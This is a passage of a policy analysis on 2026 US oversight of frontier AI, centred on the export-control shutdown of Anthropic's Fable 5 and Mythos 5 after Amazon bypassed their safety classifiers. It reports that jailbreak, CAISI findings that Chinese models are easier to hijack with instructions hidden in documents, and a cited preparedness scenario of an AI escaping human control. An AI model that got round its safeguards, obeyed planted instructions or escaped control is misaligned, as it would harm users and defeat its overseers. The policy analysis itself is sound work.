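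An ordinary licensing system would at least have published rules. De Mooy accepts that governments may review models with advanced cyber abilities, as they have long reviewed other technology with military uses. When it controlled encryption exports, the government published the key lengths above which controls applied but kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI and a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The table applies her five questions to what is known.

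| Question | Executive order | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified cyber threshold, as the NSA director decides | Closed models, under terms that officials have not clearly defined |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days before partners get access, then no stated limit | 13 days between limited and general release of GPT-5.6 |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and government choose | About 100 organisations in August, with no published criteria |
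| How can a developer appeal? | No procedure | No known procedure |
| What does the public learn? | No duty to publish | Leaks and heavily redacted documents |

De Mooy also mentions a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI published findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction evidently had exceptions.

### What review costs large and small companies

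A large developer waiting a month for a review can keep selling its older models. Suppose a start-up has only one model to sell, spends $3 million a month and has $18 million left. A month's wait would use up a sixth of that money before the model earned anything. The delay is worse if the model is nearly ready when submitted, because the start-up can't use the wait to finish its work.

The framework probably leaves out companies with less advanced models, so many small developers will avoid this burden. But Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. They also can't easily prepare for a review whose rules they have never seen. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little. Stan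 (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right want the text published.

Exemption also helps a developer trying to catch up, because it faces fewer obstacles than the leaders. Whether an exempt developer benefits overall depends on how much customers value a government review. A bank might value it highly, while a three-person software firm would probably care more about price.

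The main drawback for customers is the wait for access. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners, according to Just Security. A large company can pay lawyers to do that, but De Mooy doubts that smaller firms and independent researchers will ever have the standing to negotiate. During GPT-5.6's limited release, a firm on the list could start building products with the model while its competitors waited. A two-week wait is a small disadvantage, but the order would allow a much longer wait.

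Customers also have to consider that the government may switch off a model they already use. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks learned this when Anthropic's models went offline. A big company can keep contracts with several developers and test its software on all their models, which is harder for a small firm that has built its only product around one model.

### Proposals for a statute

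The leading developers say they would prefer a law to requests from officials. In June, Anthropic asked for a review process set by law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", Axios reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. After finishing a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

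Amodei's plan goes well beyond the executive order. The order concerns release, so its 30 days would never apply to a developer that kept a powerful model for its own researchers. Amodei's waiting period covers that case. His plan would also make review compulsory, which would close a gap the Congressional Research Service identified by preventing a major developer from declining to take part.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. AEI, a conservative think tank, had warned in May that licensing could become a "competitive moat" that shuts out new developers. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. But Just Security argues that unwritten discretion also favors the biggest companies,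 because they have the best access to the officials who exercise it. A law that applied only to the strongest models, with published thresholds and a right of appeal, would probably treat small developers better than the present system does, but Sacks's objection would hold if the law also covered weaker models.

Congress had passed no such law by September. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that the public can question its decisions. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Some people worried about China also want a formal body. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models and that the voluntary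 approach has failed.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026, the debate shifted from which models companies may release to what they may discover with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secure. According to a New York Times report that Digg summarised, the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

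The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. This is some evidence that companies do not now have to do whatever national security officials ask, though this request did not concern product approval.

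The NSA's concern is reasonable, because replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, and an attacker who learned of a weakness could exploit it in the meantime or decode messages stored long before. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. Other users of the method therefore have reason to want someone besides the NSA to help decide how long to wait.

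The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign laboratory can find the same weakness a few months later, an American pause mostly delays the people who would design a replacement. The argument allows keeping the details of an attack private until users have had time to switch, which is roughly what the two companies say they are doing. It is much harder to reconcile with stopping the search for weaknesses, because defenders can't replace a method they don't know is broken.

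## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under export control. Anthropic turned both off for every customer in the world that evening. The public had been using one of them, Claude Fable 5, for three days.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

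Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general release with what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied.

The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Because classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests, Anthropic set them to also block many that were probably harmless. It hoped that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only this harmless "safety margin" and not the dangerous abilities.

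| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Approved for listed U.S. organisations |
| June 30 | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Back for approved U.S. organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

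### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its launch and found a way around some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the problem on a call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

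Senior officials met the next morning and then tried to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Amodei spoke with officials three times that day and argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement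 would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

### The competing accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on X the next day. He claimed that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards, and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly". Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes him describing the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that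 the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, testers including the U.S. government and the UK's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

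Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

These were the company's own tests, but security experts who knew about the findings said much the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described it as odd that the abilities in the report were, "by all accounts", not cutting-edge.

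The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that Amazon got past a safeguard and that Anthropic kept the model online when officials asked it not to. On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, so its marginal risk was close to zero. Officials could still fear that someone would find a broader bypass and use abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic had written that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But that risk already existed on June 9, when the government let the release go ahead, and Amazon's report did little to increase it.

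The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to judge. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic evidently thought there was little to fix. In any case, a company can withdraw a model in 90 minutes but probably can't retrain and test a safeguard in that time.

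The government has also given an incomplete account of its analysis. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did not think the original safeguards were weak, though the NSA may have had other evidence that it could not publish.

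### The suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

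Several things made the June order look like a continuation of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, though an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. When Anthropic brought in an outside security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, the administration portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

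The administration's allies denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Security officials were worried before Fable 5 came out, which is better evidence against a purely political motive. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

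Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the shutdown. The NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's launch. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

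Amazon is unlikely to have joined a political vendetta against Anthropic, since it has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Two weeks later, the administration also asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

The security concern therefore looks genuine, though months of mutual distrust probably made officials quicker to use a harsh measure. However, the official explanation, that Anthropic failed to fix the bypass in Fable 5, cannot be the whole reason if officials were already considering controls because of Chinese access to Mythos.

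Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm by repeatedly saying that models of this class were too dangerous to give the public without strong safeguards. On June 10 Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote, "One reaps what one sows," according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But Amodei had asked for independent assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic got neither before the order took effect.

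### The law behind the letter

BIS usually changes export rules by publishing new ones. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review.

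Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach "military-intelligence" users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

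The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export doctrine. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The doctrine does not cover U.S. citizens or permanent residents. The rule makes sense for technology such as a chip design, because an engineer who has studied the design can take the knowledge home.

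It is much less clear that somebody who asks Fable 5 a question receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes Anthropic's engineers, who may work directly with the weights, from customers, who see only the model's answers. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

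Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal the model, because a rival with enough of them can distill it. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison isn't exact, since distillation now happens on an industrial scale. But distillation takes a huge number of answers, so it is a poor reason to treat one customer's question as an export.

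Another theory is that some answers count as technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that those items could include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might then be an export, but a summary of a contract would not. Lutnick's letter, however, controlled the models as a whole. To justify this, Rozenshtein writes, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

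Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The older control on model weights, which BIS had stopped enforcing in 2025, would not have applied to ordinary users either, because they never receive the weights.

### A rule about spies applied to all foreigners

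Even if answering a question is an export, section 744.22 concerns the military-intelligence services of particular countries, whereas the letter covered everyone who was not American, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

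Checking who customers are and monitoring what they do would address the danger more directly than such a broad order. The practical argument for the order is that banning only China and Russia would have changed little, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. Hostile intelligence services have obtained Claude anyway, and a Chinese officer could pose as a customer in Singapore. But the officer could also pose as an American, or pay one to open an account. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have cut off a programmer in Toronto while a spy's American front company kept its access.

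### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up in San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 Legion sued the government in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statutes.

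Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The complaint probably overstated the damage. Legion had access to Fable 5 for only three days, and Opus 4.8 remained available. Legion also said it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors, but they had lost Fable 5 too. The complaint is stronger on its broader point that a small company had built its product on a service the government could shut off in an evening, and learned of no way to object except a lawsuit.

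Customers also had to work out whether they were still using the models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and outside services that might send requests to either model, and to find out which foreign employees could use them. A start-up without a bank's compliance department may have to take a programmer off its product to do this work.

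### Defenders and allies

On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. It had over 40 signers by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The signers argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

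They complained that Amazon's findings involved work that defenders do every day. Security teams often write code to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it, and an attacker could use the same code to break in. Moussouris thought that any fix for the bypass would also make the model less useful to defenders.

The signers were right that attackers had substitutes, since other public models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. But the loss of Fable 5 alone may not have hurt defenders much, because its safeguards already blocked a good deal of ordinary security work, as some professionals had complained. Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse for the few partners who had it. Nobody has published figures on flaws that went unfixed during the shutdown.

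The order also locked out the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, so the U.S. government lost the help of one of the few organisations able to assess how serious the problem was. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Just Security points out that a week before the shutdown, a presidential memorandum had directed American agencies to ensure that no vendor could cut off AI systems their missions depended on. The shutdown gave allied governments reason to want the same protection against being cut off by Washington.

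### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended on June 16 without a deal. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that certain trusted partners could have access to Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

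Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if the main concern was who used the models, since the government knew every organisation on the list and almost nothing about Fable 5's millions of users.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how many. Even a small error rate could affect many people. Suppose customers send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that stops 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. Opus 4.8 would still answer them, so most users would get a somewhat weaker answer rather than none. Security staff would lose more, because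 they make the kind of request the classifier is meant to catch.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four questions:

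1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

The first question is about marginal risk. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on it.

### Acting before there was a plan

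The best defence of the shutdown is that it was reversible. Officials had a few hours to judge a credible company's warning about a model whose own developer called it dangerous. If they had waited and been wrong, a hostile service might have used the model to do permanent damage. Closing the hosted model left its users without it for 19 days.

Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on how much danger it removed. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it cost customers $200 million and that a serious attack would cost $10 billion. The shutdown would then have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of such an attack during those 19 days by at least two percentage points. Blocking abilities that GPT-5.5 also had could not have lowered the chance that much. The reduction had to come from preventing somebody from breaking through to the full abilities of Mythos 5 during that time, and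 no published evidence shows that anyone was close.

Officials might have made that comparison first if they had a procedure for it. The classified tests that the executive order called for did not exist yet. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match what was in Amazon's report, and CAISI could presumably have checked this within days. There were milder options in the meantime. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could probably have sent all security questions there for a week, which would have inconvenienced defenders but not lawyers or most other users. A prepared order would also have exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The government did not exempt them until two weeks later.

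No one outside the government knew what would end the ban. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) warns against demanding safeguards that nobody can bypass, because no developer can build them. Officials had reportedly asked for such safeguards during the talks, but they eventually accepted a classifier that stops one known technique most of the time.

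Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control to tell all developers which technical abilities concern it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same agency was allowing sales of high-end AI chips to China. Kessler seemed less troubled, telling the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

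That threat may make developers more careful, but it could also make flaws harder to find. Some Amazon employees joked afterwards that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. AI companies rely on outsiders to report weaknesses, and a researcher who thinks reporting a flaw could lead to millions of people losing access to a model may not report it.

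## Preparing for models that cannot be held back

U.S. officials can delay a model's release only if U.S. law reaches the company releasing it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. On June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Washington had no way to stop it. Lawfare reports that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware.

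### What export controls can still do

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". The U.S. government has some control over an open model at several points before it reaches a foreign user, and none afterwards.

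| Point | What a control could achieve | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Slow down the next model | BIS widened its licence rules in November |
| Answers from American models | Make distillation harder | Companies ban accounts; the Treasury has threatened sanctions |
| Publication by an American developer | Keep the weights from spreading | No general restriction |
| Hosting in the United States | Keep American companies from offering the model | Officials have weighed several restrictions |
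| A copy on a foreign computer | Nothing | – |

BIS has deliberately left the third point alone because it judged in January 2025 that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks.

The main recent action on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. Exporters now need a licence from the Bureau (BIS) to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim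 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on closed model weights, 18 months after BIS had announced that it would.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from this rule and from American companies' efforts against distillation. If that continues, open models could fall further behind closed ones, which would give defenders more time. The rule will do little about models that are already public. A state would need a lot of chips to retrain one extensively, but an intelligence service could get enough to run one.

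### The proposed restrictions after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. American officials accused Moonshot of building the model with restricted chips, some of them in Thailand, and of distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models.

The accusation about Fable 5 looks weak. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timeline made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect. Fable 5 had been publicly available for fewer than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 appeared. The broader suspicion is better supported, because Anthropic separately reported that Moonshot was saving Claude's answers for training.

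Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 revived several ideas that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence.
- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
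- Commerce could use its powers over technology supply chains to restrict the models directly.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese laboratories, to discourage companies from using their models.

Officials who feared slowing innovation had blocked all four proposals. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the ones most worried about security had more influence. Other proposals included a ban on Chinese models in government systems and emergency economic powers.

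In early September, the administration was still weighing an Entity List designation for Moonshot and the order on host liability, according to Lawfare, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The government's review of frontier models does not settle how to treat Chinese models, which Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes as a separate fight over access and procurement. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the real pressure was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and consisted of procurement rules, threats of listing, and public campaigns against companies that used the models. Such pressure is harder to challenge in court than a ban, because customers and regulators may only hint that a company should switch models.

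An Entity List designation might also do less than officials hope, though Axios' source thought it would effectively cut off American access. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two popular American coding tools, offer its models. The list restricts exports to a company, and downloading a file from that company exports nothing to it. A measure against Moonshot could have more effect on large hosts, because Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the government could forbid such agreements.

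The supply-chain powers are a firmer legal route. Commerce used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. It could also use them to bar American companies from hosting particular Chinese models.

### What a ban would cost and whom it would stop

Such a ban would raise costs for American firms that use Chinese models. If Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than closed American ones, as an OpenRouter analyst estimated, a firm that now spends $10,000 a month on a Chinese model would have to spend $25,000 to $100,000 a month for the same amount of use of a closed American one. It could spend less by choosing an American open model, though the best of these are weaker than the best Chinese ones.

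Host liability would fall hardest on small companies, because nobody can guarantee that a model is secure and a small company could not survive a large claim. Bigger hosts might drop the models. Microsoft already tells customers that it has not evaluated the Chinese open models it offers but does not sell directly, and it leaves that evaluation to the customers.

A ban would barely affect a hostile intelligence service, because an officer can run Kimi K3 on a government computer in Moscow without an American host or licence. It would keep other attackers from renting the model from American companies, but most could rent it elsewhere, from hosts that are less likely to share their records with American investigators. A ban would also take some revenue from Chinese developers, though they earn nothing from many of the people who download their weights.

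Defenders could lose more from a ban. Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, would have had to look for another open model in the middle of the incident.

The better argument for restrictions is that a Chinese model might harm the American firm using it. CAISI found that Chinese models were easier to hijack with instructions hidden in a web page or document. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. These are good reasons to keep such models out of weapons systems and perhaps power stations, but they are unrelated to what a foreign intelligence service could do with the same weights.

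Both Just Security articles reject a general ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, recommends testing Chinese models, publishing the results and then restricting particular uses. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would let any model onto the American market if it passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. In response to the objection that China would refuse, it points out that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit their models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. In any case, American testers do not need a Chinese developer's permission to download public weights. Either policy would give the government a reason to test foreign models quickly, and the tests would be useful even if the government restricted none of the models.

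### What a contingency plan contains

Zelikow and colleagues ended their 2024 essay with the possibility that nobody could limit the spread of dangerous abilities. Governments would then have "an even greater need" to evaluate threats and develop countermeasures, they wrote, and would depend even more on private companies to help. Officials who cannot delay a model can still use tests to learn what defenders are about to face.

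*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on planning for terrorism and pandemics, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. It considers three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

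None of these begins with a foreign company deliberately publishing a strong model, so some of the paper's ten recommendations are of little use in that case. The U.S. government can interview employees and place auditors at American laboratories, but not at laboratories in Beijing. It could still adopt the paper's other proposals, which include written plans with triggers, regular drills, a staffed hotline, an emergency unit, and a clear division of work among agencies.

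*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers similar topics. It calls for a government that can notice new dangers, change policy quickly and contain incidents. It proposes making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and preparing responses to particular scenarios in advance, including a plan for compulsory testing if voluntary cooperation fails. The table combines the two sets of proposals with what the government and companies have since put in place.

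| Part of a plan | What it involves | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Test results or events that start the plan | A classified cyber threshold, used to review closed models |
| Lead agency | One office with the job of calling in the others | Work divided among CAISI, the NSA, CISA and White House offices |
| Powers agreed in advance | A draft order and a legal basis for each likely step | Existing trade powers, with no published plan for using them |
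| Exercises | Agencies and companies rehearse together | RAND's games for policymakers and experts |
| Countermeasures | Fixes for flaws, and tools for defenders | The Gold Eagle clearinghouse and company programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak |
| Recovery | Backups, manual operation, and a review afterwards | CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents |

A useful trigger links a particular finding to a particular action. For example, if CAISI finds a downloadable model that can break into a hardened network without help, the plan might be for CISA to warn operators the same day and for more defenders to get access to the strongest closed models. Without a planned action, officials would have to start discussing what to do after receiving an alarming result.

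The shutdown of Fable 5 shows why a hotline and prepared orders would help. Amazon's warning reached the White House in passing, and officials had to improvise a response. CNAS also wants a formal review after each incident.

Exercises show planners what they lack. Players in RAND's games wished they had specialists, backups and a written shutdown plan, all of which would take months to arrange. A drill run by the agencies themselves would also test practical details, such as whether anyone answers the phone at a regional water company on a Sunday.

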